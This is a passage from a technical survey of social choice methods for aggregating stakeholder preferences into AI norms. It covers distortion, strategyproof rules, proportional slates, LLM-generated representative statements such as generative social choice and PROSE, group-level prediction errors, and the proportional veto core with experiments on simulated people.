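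A guarantee of one occasion in 730 is close to worthless, but a group with a shared first choice doesn't have to rely on it. The ballots show that choice, and following the favourite of a randomly chosen stakeholder gives that choice exactly 10 per cent. People who agree only on lower-ranked options are at risk. If ten people have different favourites but all rank the same draft fourth, the developer cannot tell whether they value that draft nearly as much as their favourites or not at all. Following a random stakeholder's favourite doesn't help here, and the method's worst-case factor can be about as large as the number of options.

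A developer could combine the two methods by using a random favourite half the time and the best hedged mixture the other half. A group with a shared favourite would then get at least half its proportional share, and the worst-case score would at most double.

Actual rankings may also be much less awkward than the tournament pattern. Suppose the groups of 60, 30 and 10 are choosing whether the model should give few, some or many warnings. The 60 rank the options few, some, many; the 30 rank them some, few, many; and the 10 rank them many, some, few. Giving "few" 60 per cent, "some" 30 per cent and "many" 10 per cent has a worst-case score of 1.92. The best mixture gives them 49, 38 and 13 per cent, for a score of 1.67, while the general bound for three options is 5.6. "Some" gains because everyone who doesn't rank it first ranks it second. A developer can do this calculation whenever people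 have ranked the options, and the result is more informative than the general bound.

### Total utility and false rankings

*Distortion* measures the same kind of loss for total utility. It is the largest possible ratio, over all utilities consistent with the rankings, of the best option's total utility to the chosen mixture's total. The measure needs an assumption about scale, usually that each person's utilities add up to 1, because otherwise a few people with enormous utilities could outweigh everyone else.

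For the three people above, the mixture with the lowest distortion, 1.54, gives 59 per cent to A and 41 per cent to B, which is nearly the same as the fairest mixture. But as the number of options grows, distortion gets much worse than the fairness score. Ebadian and colleagues show that the best possible worst-case distortion for m options lies between √m/2 and 2√m. Somebody who likes only one option can value it at 1, while somebody who likes a hundred options equally values each at 0.01. The total value depends heavily on such differences, which proportional fairness ignores.

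The rule that keeps distortion below 2√m first draws a representative slate of √m options at random. It sets the probabilities so that, for any option left off the slate, the average number of people who prefer it to everything on the slate is at most n/√m. Half the time the rule picks an option from this slate, and otherwise it picks any option at random. The rule is designed for high total utility, but it also protects large groups because a group whose favourites it ignored might be the one that cares most.

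The general formula can be far too pessimistic here too. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a linear programme that finds the mixture with the lowest distortion for a given set of rankings, and the exact value of that distortion. In the worst case, each person again values their first few options equally and the rest at zero. The paper also gives exact worst cases for rules that choose options in proportion to the points they earn for their places in the rankings. With up to five options, distortion was significantly lower than the general bounds, and sometimes a different rule looked best.

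All of this assumes that people rank honestly. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking. Salvador Barberà proved in 1978 that any strategyproof rule that treats all people and all options alike must be a random combination of two methods. One picks a person at random and follows their first, second or later choice with fixed probabilities. The other picks two options at random and chooses between them by how many people prefer each.

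The *harmonic rule* is of this kind. On half of all occasions it picks an option at random, and on the other half it picks in proportion to points, with one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on. Its distortion is of the order of √(m log m), so honesty costs little when the goal is total utility. For proportional fairness, the cost is much higher, because no strategyproof rule can do better than the order of √m. The proofs of Ebadian and colleagues imply the following limits on what a rule can guarantee in the worst case:

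| Options | Fairness score, best rule | Fairness score, best strategyproof rule | Distortion, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 to 17 | over 20 | 16 to 63 |
| 30 million (slates of 10 from 30 clauses) | 12 to 38 | over 3,800 | 2,700 to 11,000 |
| 2⁵⁰ (any selection from 50 clauses) | 25 to 73 | over 23 million | 17 million to 67 million |

In a large consultation, a developer would probably give up more by insisting on a strategyproof rule than by accepting some risk of manipulation.

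### Slates that people rank

A constitution usually has to be a single slate rather than a mixture of slates. Rankings contain no utilities to multiply, so researchers relax the core for ranked slates by requiring a group to have more quotas for each place it claims.

*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) lowered the best known factor for arbitrary rankings of slates, including those in which clauses depend on one another, from 32 to 6.24. The result assumes only that adding a clause never makes a slate worse for anyone. In the paper's imaginary market, each person has a random income, faces personal prices for slates and buys the highest-ranked slate they can afford. The random income makes up for the missing utilities. As a slate's price rises, the chance that a person buys it falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at once, which ensures that the market has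 an equilibrium.

Song and Nguyen use the equilibrium to construct a lottery over slates, each of which protects some of the stakeholders. Everyone has at least a 63 per cent chance of being protected with a factor of 2, and about 95 per cent with a factor of 4. To protect everyone with one slate, the method uses most of the places for a slate that protects most people. It then repeats the process for those left out, with fewer places each time, and combines the results. A fast version reaches a factor of 11.6, as long as the number of rival slates to check is manageable.

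Even a factor of 6.24 guarantees small groups nothing on a short slate. With 100 people and ten places, a group needs at least 63 members to claim one place, so the slate that gives all ten places to the group of 60 still meets the guarantee. Better methods could lower the factor, but no method can guarantee one below 2.

The figures improve if the only permitted objection is that people prefer one omitted clause to everything on the slate. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, prove that for any number β between 0 and 1, some slate of k clauses limits the support for every such objection to a fraction

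β + (1 − β)^k

of the stakeholders. For five clauses, the best choice of β gives about 0.47, so no omitted clause can have a majority who prefer it to all five. For ten clauses, the limit is about 0.30. In a population of 100, a group of 31 could not all prefer the same omitted clause to the entire slate, but the group of 30 still could.

A long constitution passes this test easily, because a person with one well-liked clause among a hundred has no complaint. Song and colleagues therefore also compare the omitted clause with each person's second, third or later favourite on the slate. For very long slates, they come close to guaranteeing that no majority prefers an omitted clause to the median clause on their own list. Under the core, a group could also propose several clauses together, which these results do not cover.

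### A few questions about intensity

Much of the loss would disappear if the developer knew even roughly how much people value the options. Suppose each of its estimates lies between half the true utility and the true utility. The mixture that maximises Nash welfare for these estimates then has a true score of at most 2, however many options there are, because each person's true factor is at most twice the estimated one.

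Only the ratios between one person's utilities matter, so the developer could ask which options are at least half as good as that person's favourite. If someone has already ranked 1,000 options, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find the cut-off. Further cut-offs at a quarter, an eighth and so on would group the rest. Grouping options that are almost worthless to someone would take many more cut-offs, but the developer could stop at a level too low to affect the outcome much.

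The published results on such questions mostly concern total utility. Ebadian and colleagues describe earlier work in which distortion stays below a constant even though the number of questions per person grows only with the square of log m. For participatory budgeting, asking people which projects are worth at least a stated amount lowers distortion from order √m · log m to order log² m. Ebadian and colleagues leave the equivalent study for proportional fairness to future work.

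Pulyassary and Swamy (2025), in *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election*, use a model in which people and candidates have positions in a space. The aim is to choose a slate that keeps down the total of people's distances to their nearest member, the largest such distance, or something in between. Their main results also assume that the candidates are the people themselves.

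Rankings alone can be useless for keeping travel distances small. Suppose four people must choose three of themselves, and they form two pairs in which each person ranks themselves first and their partner second. Whoever is left out has to travel to their partner, so that person should come from the closer pair. One pair may live a thousand times farther apart than the other, but the rankings don't show which. Asking each pair one question would settle it. In general, Pulyassary and Swamy's method keeps the travel distance within a constant factor of the best possible, using a number of questions per person that grows with log k · log n, for k places and n people.

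Gadekar, Gionis and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information*, add a minimum number of places for each demographic group and minimise the distance for the worst-off person. Their first method gets within a factor of 3 of the smallest possible distance. It asks 2k² questions to fill k places, or 200 for ten places, however many people take part. For large slates, a second method needs far fewer questions but gets only within a factor of 5. Both methods require the organiser to know which group each person belongs to, so they cannot reserve places for a group that can be identified only from people's answers.

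### Distances between options

Placing people and options in a space also makes the rankings more informative. If someone is close to both A and B, then A and B must be close to each other, which limits how differently anyone else can feel about them. When a single option is chosen outright, this lowers the worst-case loss from a factor of order m² to a factor of 3.

A slate of k options is α-proportional if there is no omitted option that some group of at least n/k people all find closer, by more than a factor of α, than their nearest option on the slate. *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* (2025) proves that rankings are always enough to achieve α = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24, and that no rule based on rankings can guarantee a smaller α. If the distances are known, an existing method achieves 2.41. The proof treats people as if they approved their first r options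 and requires justified representation for every r. A somewhat stricter version of this requirement gives a factor of 4 + √13 ≈ 7.6 for a form of the core.

These factors do not grow with the number of options. They are also consistent with the example of the two pairs, where the quota is 4/3 and so the one person left out is too small a group to object.

Measuring cost by the nearest item suits a developer who offers several versions of a model and lets each user pick one. It suits a constitution less well because every clause applies to everybody, so a clause that someone dislikes can affect them even if another clause is exactly what they wanted.

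### Preferences along a line

*Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) uses a natural order among the options, such as from strict to permissive, to ask fewer questions. It works with approvals instead of rankings, so the hidden information is which options people approve, not how strongly they feel.

In the model, the candidates lie on a line and each person approves every candidate within some interval. The line has several separate segments, much like political parties, and each person's interval falls within one of them. The organiser knows how likely people are to belong to each segment and how the ends of their intervals are distributed, and can ask whether someone approves a particular candidate or whether every candidate they approve lies between two given points.

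With these two kinds of question, the average number of questions needed to learn a person's whole ballot grows with log m instead of m, and the organiser can then compute a slate in the core. A weaker guarantee, PJR+, needs even fewer questions. It covers the same groups as EJR+, but counts all the chosen candidates that a group's members approve between them. For PJR+, the average number of questions per person grows with the logarithm of the number of places times the number of segments, and does not depend on the number of candidates. Springham and colleagues mention an online debate on climate law in Austria that produced over 1,000 comments, far too many for each participant to judge.

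## Representative slates when the options are unlimited

An organiser can list every comment in a debate, even if there are 1,000, but cannot list every possible norm. Participants in a consultation judge only a small part of what others have written, and the statement that would suit a group best may be one that nobody has written.

### Votes on a small part of the list

On Polis, an open-source platform that governments have used for consultations, participants submit comments and vote on one another's. A discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan attracted 197 comments, but the average participant voted on fewer than eleven of them. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of a few representative comments as an approval election in which most of each ballot is missing.

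Suppose the organiser decides beforehand which comments each participant will see. The slate has two places, so the quota is half the participants. Half approve only comment A, and the other half approve both B and C. Justified representation requires A on the slate, but all three comments have 50 per cent support. Only a participant who votes on two of the three can reveal that B and C have the same supporters and A has different ones. If nobody does, the organiser has to guess, and a random pair leaves out A a third of the time. A set of 197 comments contains 19,306 pairs, and the organiser doesn't know which ones matter. For longer slates, the pattern may be visible only in votes on larger sets of comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for long enough slates, any plan fixed in advance needs on the order of m¹¹ participants for m comments.

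Choosing the questions as the votes come in takes far fewer people. The method adapts the swapping shortcut for Proportional Approval Voting (PAV). Each participant votes on the whole current slate and a few other comments. The software uses these votes to estimate how much each omitted comment would add to the PAV score, swaps in the best one and shows the new slate to new participants. When no omitted comment would add enough, the slate very probably meets extended justified representation (EJR). The number of participants required grows slightly faster than the number of comments and with roughly the sixth power of the number of places. For 197 comments, five places and 20 votes per person, the proven bound for 95 per cent confidence is still over four billion people.

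In practice, a few hundred people may be enough. Halpern and colleagues tested the idea on 13 Polis discussions with up to 1,000 participants, who cast 20 votes each. A refined version, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, passed a strict test for EJR in 83 per cent of runs. Simply choosing the most approved comments failed the same test in 38 per cent of cases, even with access to every vote. However, the electorates were partly artificial because the researchers used software to predict votes that participants had not cast. In a live consultation, the guarantee also does not cover comments submitted too late for enough people to vote on them, so the organiser would need a deadline for submissions.

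Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, aim instead for coverage, where as many people as possible approve at least one comment on the slate. Coverage is a weaker goal than proportionality, since a slate that gives groups of 60, 30 and 10 one, one and eight comments respectively still covers everybody. It also takes fewer votes to achieve, because the number of single votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of comments. But if people sometimes give the wrong answer, perhaps because they are tired of voting, the worst case requires about as many votes as asking everybody about every comment. Tests on Polis data again went much better than the worst case.

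Other researchers accept that the ballots are incomplete. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) studies how to tell whether a slate provides justified representation no matter how the missing votes turn out. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Uncertainty* (2024) assigns probabilities, which could come from a machine-learning model, to the missing approvals and looks for the slate most likely to provide justified representation.

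### Writing new statements and predicting ratings

All these methods choose among comments that people have already submitted. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction by using a language model for two tasks. A *generative query*, Gen(S, r), requests the statement that maximises the rth-highest utility in a group S. If r is the size of the group, the query maximises the utility of the least satisfied member. If r is 1, the result can be a statement that only one person likes. A *discriminative query*, Disc(i, α), requests person i's utility for statement α, which the model has to predict from what that person has written.

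With 100 people and five places, the procedure works as follows:

1. Request the statement whose 20th-highest utility among the remaining people is as high as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Predict how much each remaining person values it.
3. Assign it to the 20 people who value it most, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with everyone else until the slate is full.

If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* (BJR). For n people and k places, BJR requires a way to assign each person i to one statement ω(i), with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), that leaves no group with a fair complaint. A group S has a fair complaint if it contains at least n/k people and there are a statement α and a threshold θ for which

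u_i(α) ≥ θ and u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S.

The guarantee is proportional because each statement represents an equal number of people. In the example of ten places for groups of 60, 30 and 10, the slate divided eight, one and one meets ordinary justified representation but fails BJR, because the single clause for the group of 30 can represent only ten of them. The other 20 are assigned to clauses they don't approve, and there are enough of them to be entitled to another. The slate passes only if it gives the groups six, three and one.

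The shared threshold is also necessary. If 20 people could object whenever they all preferred α to their assigned statements, some electorates would have no acceptable slate. But the threshold requires comparing ratings between people, so it matters whether "mostly agree" means the same to everyone.

### Why the guarantee covers every possible statement

If at least 20 people value a statement α at θ or more, whether or not anyone has ever written it, the group has no fair complaint, because at least one member gets a utility of at least θ. When the procedure begins the first round in which it sets aside a member of this group, all of them are still present, so α would give the 20th-highest person a utility of at least θ. The generative query returns the best statement available, so its 20th-highest utility is at least θ too. The member whom the procedure sets aside is among the 20 who value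 that statement most, and therefore gets at least θ.

This argument works without a list of statements, but the model must find the best of all possible sentences, and nobody can verify that it has done so. The model must also take account of everyone remaining in a single query, and a consultation with a million people would not fit into one prompt.

Smaller queries can fail badly. Suppose each query can cover only 16 of the 100 people. One statement would please everybody, but every set of 16 also has a statement that pleases only its own members. Each query could then return one of these narrow statements, and five of them would please at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 with no statement they like.

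Fish and colleagues consider such cases contrived, because real opinions have more structure. They measure this structure by d, the size of the largest group of people in which every subset has a statement that its members like and the rest of the group don't. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people like statements close to their own position, d is 4. Random samples of the order of k⁴(d + log(k/δ)) people are then enough to give BJR with a failure probability of at most δ. The sample size doesn't depend on the population size, but grows quickly with the length of the slate.

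### A hundred people on chatbot personalisation

In November 2023 Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. OpenAI paid for the study under a grant programme on democratic input to AI. The researchers recruited 100 US residents whose mix of ages, genders and races mirrored the population. They answered four questions in their own words and rated how well each of six sample statements captured their opinion, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "perfectly".

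GPT-4 then predicted people's ratings and wrote the statements. To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of each person's six ratings at a time. The predicted ratings were usually within one step of the true ones but leaned towards the middle of the scale. This lean does no harm if it affects everybody alike, because the procedure depends only on the order of the ratings.

Writing good statements was harder. When GPT-4 was given a large group at once, it tended to produce bland statements, and its output depended little on how many people it was supposed to satisfy. The researchers therefore had it write several candidates for smaller groups, most successfully for a random person and the five to fifteen others most likely to agree with that person. They then used the predicted ratings to choose the best candidate for the slate, so the procedure searched a modest pool rather than all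 possible statements.

The final slate had five statements, each with a rule, a reason and an example:

| Statement | Most important rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Users control the extent of personalisation and the data they supply |
| 2 | Users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data |
| 3 | Privacy and data security have priority |
| 4 | The chatbot avoids false or misleading information |
| 5 | Privacy matters most, and data collection requires consent |

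A new sample of 100 US residents rated all five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the 100, 75 said that their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Nobody rated another statement higher than their assigned one. Any group of 20 with a fair complaint would have to come almost entirely from the 25 who did not answer "perfectly", so a violation of BJR seems unlikely in this sample.

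The repetition has a basis in what people wrote, since 72 of the 100 participants in the first survey raised privacy or user control without prompting. BJR allots places by number of people, not by topic, so those 72 were due about four of the five places. The 93 per cent shows that people found the slate acceptable, but not how much the procedure contributed. Few people object to privacy, and the researchers did not ask the second sample about a rival slate, such as one that GPT-4 had written without reading any answers.

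### Imperfect answers and a limit on words

In a follow-up paper, also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If 100 people share 200 words, each person controls two, so a statement of 40 words needs 20 supporters. The procedure starts at the top of the rating scale and adds statements that have enough supporters at that level to cover their length, assigning people to each one. When no more statements qualify, it moves down a level.

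They also calculate how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes:

| Error | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| β | Largest error in any predicted rating | Raises the loss a group may suffer by 2β |
| δ | Shortfall in how highly supporters rate the generated statement | Raises that loss by δ |
| γ | Supporters of the generated statement, as a share of the best statement's | Multiplies the group size needed by 1/γ |
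| μ | Share of the permitted length that the model effectively searches | Multiplies the group size needed by 1/μ |

The factor of 2 for β arises because prediction errors can worsen the result in two ways. They can cause the procedure to overlook a good statement's supporters until it has moved to a lower level, and then to assign someone to a statement that this person likes less than the model predicts.

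Suppose people rate statements from 1 to 6, β and δ are both 1, and γ and μ are both 0.8. A group that would normally need 20 members now needs 32. Even then, a group whose members would all rate a missing statement 6 has a guaranteed claim only if each of them got a statement worth 1 or 2. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can improve on the loss of 2β + δ, and that the group size is close to the best possible. In their simulations of artificial opinions with random errors, the results were much better than these limits.

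Their software, PROSE, uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. They tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words, and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164. A separate, more expensive use of GPT-4o estimated how each person would rate their assigned statement, from 1 to 6:

| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
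|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement per cluster of similar people | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first every time. The version with five statements did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long, apparently because five statements could not cover the range of opinion. The researchers also checked whether 100 other statements from each run gave any group a fair complaint against each method's slate. Between 5 and 19 per cent did for PROSE, compared with 13 to 68 per cent for the other methods.

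No person rated any of these slates, though. The predictions PROSE used correlated only weakly with the predictions used to score it. This makes the comparison more independent, but at least one set of predictions must often have been wrong. For the obesity drug, a prompt that contained none of the reviews scored fairly close to PROSE, so part of the score may reflect what GPT-4o already expected patients to think.

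### Errors that fall on one group

The largest error matters because a model can be accurate on average and still fail a whole group. Suppose 100 people rate statements from 0 to 4, and the slate has five places. Eighty people form four groups of 20, each with a statement that its members rate 4, and the model predicts all their ratings correctly. The other 20 write informally, and the model gets their ratings wrong. They would rate a statement about their own concerns 4, but the model predicts 2. They would rate a general statement about privacy 1, but the model predicts 3.

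The first four rounds serve the 80, leaving only the misread group in the fifth, and the procedure gives them the privacy statement. According to the predictions, the average person gets a statement worth 3.8, but 20 people, a full quota, actually get one worth 1 when they could have had one worth 4. The average error for these two statements is only 0.4, but β is 2, so the guarantee permits a loss of at least 4, which is the entire scale.

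If the model mistakes five members of one group for the keenest supporters of another group's statement, the procedure assigns them to that statement and leaves five of its real supporters for later. The last round then begins with the first group's other 15 members and five other people, and a bland compromise may beat the statement that the 15 want.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found errors of this kind when they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a much smaller Llama model predict how Americans voted in three presidential elections. They gave the models each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. About 85 per cent of individual predictions were correct, but the predicted vote share of some groups was off by ten points or more. That can happen when most of the mistakes within a group favour the same party. If 15 predictions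 in 100 are wrong and all 15 favour the Democrats, the group's predicted Democratic share is 15 points too high.

Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer didn't help, because it repeated its mistakes. Telling it to be fair could double the error for a group. Hiding sensitive information didn't reliably make the predictions fairer. Withholding gender reduced the largest error for any gender group by 42 per cent with Claude and 22 per cent with Llama, but withholding race raised the average group error by more than 40 per cent.

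It is also hard to predict which group will suffer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that three models predicted women's policy preferences better than men's, while two others did the reverse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that models trained to summarise news articles and official reports may misread or overlook informal comments from marginalised groups.

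*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research in which more information about each person made predictions more accurate and less biased between groups. The personalisation study gave GPT-4 each participant's own words and ratings, so its predictions may be less prone to the errors that Qi and colleagues found with short profiles. But Fish and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately for each group, and they say researchers should study such biases before anyone uses the method for important decisions.

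The best safeguard is to ask people. A second survey like theirs would probably expose the failure in the example, since about 20 of every 100 respondents would rate their assigned statement 1. It would be less useful for a slate of 50 statements, because two people in 100 would fill a quota and a few low ratings would look like noise. An organiser could also have the model write statements and participants vote on them, using the adaptive method of Halpern and colleagues. The guarantee would then cover only the statements in the pool, so participants should be able to add their own.

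### From a slate of opinions to norms

A slate can represent opinion well but give a model little guidance. In the personalisation study, participants read one scenario about whether a chatbot should break distressing news more gently to a user with depression. The slate's rule against misleading information rules out a comforting falsehood but leaves open whether the chatbot should soften the truth or decline to answer. Statement 3 calls for measures against data breaches, which are a job for the company's engineers rather than for a model in conversation.

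The slate's four statements about privacy and control do not make a model four times as careful about privacy as about truth, and the slate has no instructions for cases where the two conflict. Statements for different groups may also contradict one another, which is useful in a summary of a divided public but not in a set of norms.

BJR also does not account for how a statement affects people assigned to a different one. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and a slate of two statements. Each person has a specific statement worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and two general statements are each worth 2 to both people. BJR requires the two specific statements, because each person then has the best possible representative. The version of EJR for ratings counts the total value of the slate to each person, so it favours the general statements, which give each person 4 instead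 of 3. The specific statements are a reasonable choice for a summary of opinions, but the general ones seem better for norms that apply to everybody.

A person or model still has to turn the slate into norms, and this step can undo the slate's proportionality. Boehmer and colleagues say their method should at most inform decisions, not automate them.

Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study a way to use a slate without writing norms first. When a user raises a contentious question, the chatbot consults simulations of about ten people and combines their replies. Software picks these people anew for each question, so that large groups with similar views get their share. In theory, a random sample of about 9,000 people could stand in for eight billion, if a group is three percentage points larger than its quota and accepts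 a looser match to its views.

Prediction errors weaken this guarantee too. The theory treats views and replies as directions, and a reply's utility to a person is the cosine of the angle between the reply and that person's view. Suppose a group's members are all within 20 degrees of some reply, the simulations are within 15 degrees of the real people, and the selection software is within 10 degrees of the simulations. The guaranteed reply may then be 20 + 2 × 15 + 4 × 10 = 90 degrees from even the closest member, which would give that member zero utility.

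Kraiczy and colleagues tested the selection method on political questions and personal dilemmas, measuring how well it represented the simulations rather than the people they imitate. The method did better than random choice and a standard clustering method for every slate size from three to ten. Its success rate fell as slates grew, perhaps because smaller groups are more sensitive to prediction errors. The researchers leave the question of how the chatbot should merge the ten replies into one answer for later work, although this step determines how much of each group's share appears in that answer. A developer that needs one rule could instead look for a single statement that no group would block, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) do in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*.

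## Proportional veto over a single shared norm

A rule about dangerous chemicals has to hold in every conversation, so groups cannot take turns setting it or divide places between them. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of the rule, numbered from the most permissive (1) to the strictest (100). Of 100 stakeholders, 60 always prefer a stricter version and 40 always prefer a more permissive one. The stricter version wins a vote between any two, so majority rule selects version 100, which the 40 like least.

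In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed sharing out the power to block options instead. Under the *proportional veto core*, 30 per cent of people can block an option if they all prefer the same other options to it, and those make up more than 70 per cent of the list. With n stakeholders and m options, a group T blocks option a if there is a set of options B for which

|B|/m > 1 − |T|/n, and every member of T prefers every option in B to a.

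The core contains every option that no group can block. In the example, the 60 can block any version if they all prefer more than 40 others to it, which rules out versions 1 to 59. The 40 must all prefer more than 60 others, so they can block versions 62 to 100. The core is therefore versions 60 and 61. The majority gets a fairly strict rule, but not the strictest one.

Short lists make the veto coarser. With ten versions and 100 people, it takes 11 people to block a version they all rank last. Ten people cannot, because they would have to prefer more than 90 per cent of the list to that version, and the other nine versions are exactly 90 per cent.

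*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) discusses when the veto core is a better standard than majority rule. Suppose 60 people rank three options A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. The majority's favourite is A, but the only option in the core is B. If the options are candidates for prime minister, there is a good case for A, because B would struggle to govern against a hostile majority. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the violence. A norm for a chatbot doesn't need the majority's continued cooperation to take effect, so one of the better arguments for A doesn't apply.

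### Striking options one at a time

A procedure called vote by veto, which Dennis Mueller introduced in 1978, always finds an option in the core. In its simplest form there is one more option than there are people. Each person in turn strikes the remaining option they like least. Here is a run with four people and five drafts, using rankings from Ianovski and Kondratev:

| Person | Ranking, best to worst | Drafts still available | Strikes |
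|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, B, C, D, A | A, B, C, D, E | A |
| 2 | B, E, C, D, A | B, C, D, E | D |
| 3 | D, B, E, C, A | B, C, E | C |
| 4 | A, C, D, E, B | B, E | B |

Four strikes leave one of the five drafts, which here is draft E. No group can block it. To do so, a group of k people would have to agree on at least 5 − k drafts that they all prefer to E. But each member struck a draft while E was still available, so each prefers E to the draft they struck. That rules out k drafts, and E itself, which leaves only 4 − k.

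For other numbers of people and drafts, Moulin's version makes copies of both so that there are slightly fewer strikes than draft copies. The order of striking can change the winner. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) notes that a draft is in the core exactly when some order elects it, so whoever sets the order could pick any draft in the core. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this with *veto by consumption*, in which everyone uses up their least favourite remaining draft at the same speed. The last draft left wins.

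The core can also be too large to narrow the choice much. If a fifth person joins the four above and ranks the drafts C, A, D, B, E, no one can block a draft alone any more, and every draft except A is in the core. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with random rankings, few options and many people, the core contains half the options on average. Real opinions are less scattered than random rankings, but a developer will often need another rule to choose within the core.

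To block an option, the members of a group must all prefer the same other options. If each member only had to prefer enough other options, whichever those were, a vote could end with every option blocked. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* gives an example with two people who rank three options A, B, C and C, B, A. Each blocks the other's favourite, and together they block B because each of them likes something better, so no option is left.

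### Drafts without end

The Habermas machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is the best-known system for finding one shared text when a language model can always write another draft. It turns people's written opinions into a group statement that expresses their common ground. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that common ground here means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply.

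The machine chooses its statement by voting in two stages. A language model writes 16 candidates, and software predicts how each participant would rank them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers these preferences instead of asking for them. The machine keeps the winner and repeats the process until it has four statements, which the participants then rank themselves. Both stages use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and elects any that beats all the others by majority.

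Chooi and colleagues object that this lets a slight majority override everyone else. The machine's developers found that minority opinions influenced the final statements, but only on average across their experiments. Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every case, so they propose the veto core.

The difficulty is that 70 per cent of an endless list has no meaning. They therefore measure options with a probability distribution D over possible statements, such as the output of a language model given a fixed prompt. The size of a set S, written μ(S), is the chance that a random draw from D falls in S. A group T then blocks statement a, with tolerance ε, if everyone in T prefers everything in S to a and

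μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

With ε = 0.05, a group of 30 per cent can block a statement only if its members agree on alternatives that make up more than 75 per cent of the distribution. Some tolerance is necessary because the exact core can be empty. For example, if everyone prefers longer statements, the whole group can block any statement because they all prefer a longer one. With a tolerance of ε, the core always makes up at least a fraction ε of the distribution. This again follows from vote by veto, because if each of n people strikes a share (1 − ε)/n of the distribution, a share ε is left.

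To find a statement in this core, the organiser draws a large number of statements from D, then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes the remaining statement that person likes least, until only one is left. The model's task is simpler here than in the generative queries for representative slates, because it only has to produce ordinary samples, not the best possible statement.

### How many draws and questions

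For a tolerance ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the proof requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions. The figure is the same for a hundred people or a billion. It grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance about quadruples it.

Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. Suppose there are only two possible statements, A and B, half the people prefer each, and the tolerance ε is 0.01. If D produces A 52 per cent of the time, the half who prefer A can block B, because 0.52 is more than 0.51, and nobody can block A. If D produces A only 48 per cent of the time, the half who prefer B can block A, and nobody can block B. The organiser therefore has to find out which statement D produces more often. This is like detecting a slight bias in a coin, and the number of tosses needed grows with 1/ε². The same argument applies to the number of questions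 put to people if D produces both statements equally often and the population is split 52 to 48.

Producing a statement in the core is much easier than recognising one. With a tolerance of 0.1, 30 random draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

The proven numbers are far too large for a real consultation. Nobody can name their least favourite of 10,800 statements, and breaking the questions down into pairwise comparisons would take up to about 58 million of them. The case for using the method therefore depends on how well it works with small samples.

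### The experiments with simulated people

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on six American political topics. For each run, they took 100 fictional adults from an existing set of detailed profiles. The language model GPT-5 mini wrote a statement for each person, then ranked all 100 statements as each person would. The voting rules used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The sampling method ran veto by consumption on this sample.

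They scored each winner by its *critical ε*, the smallest tolerance at which no group among the full 100 could block it. A score of 5 percentage points means that the organiser would have to disregard 5 per cent of the population in every group before all objections failed. These are the averages for three of the topics, in percentage points:

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Trust in institutions |
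|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.28 |
| Language model, given only the topic | 1.03 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Language model, given the 20 statements | 0.55 | 1.08 | 2.38 |
| Language model, given the 20 people's profiles | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
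| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.72 |

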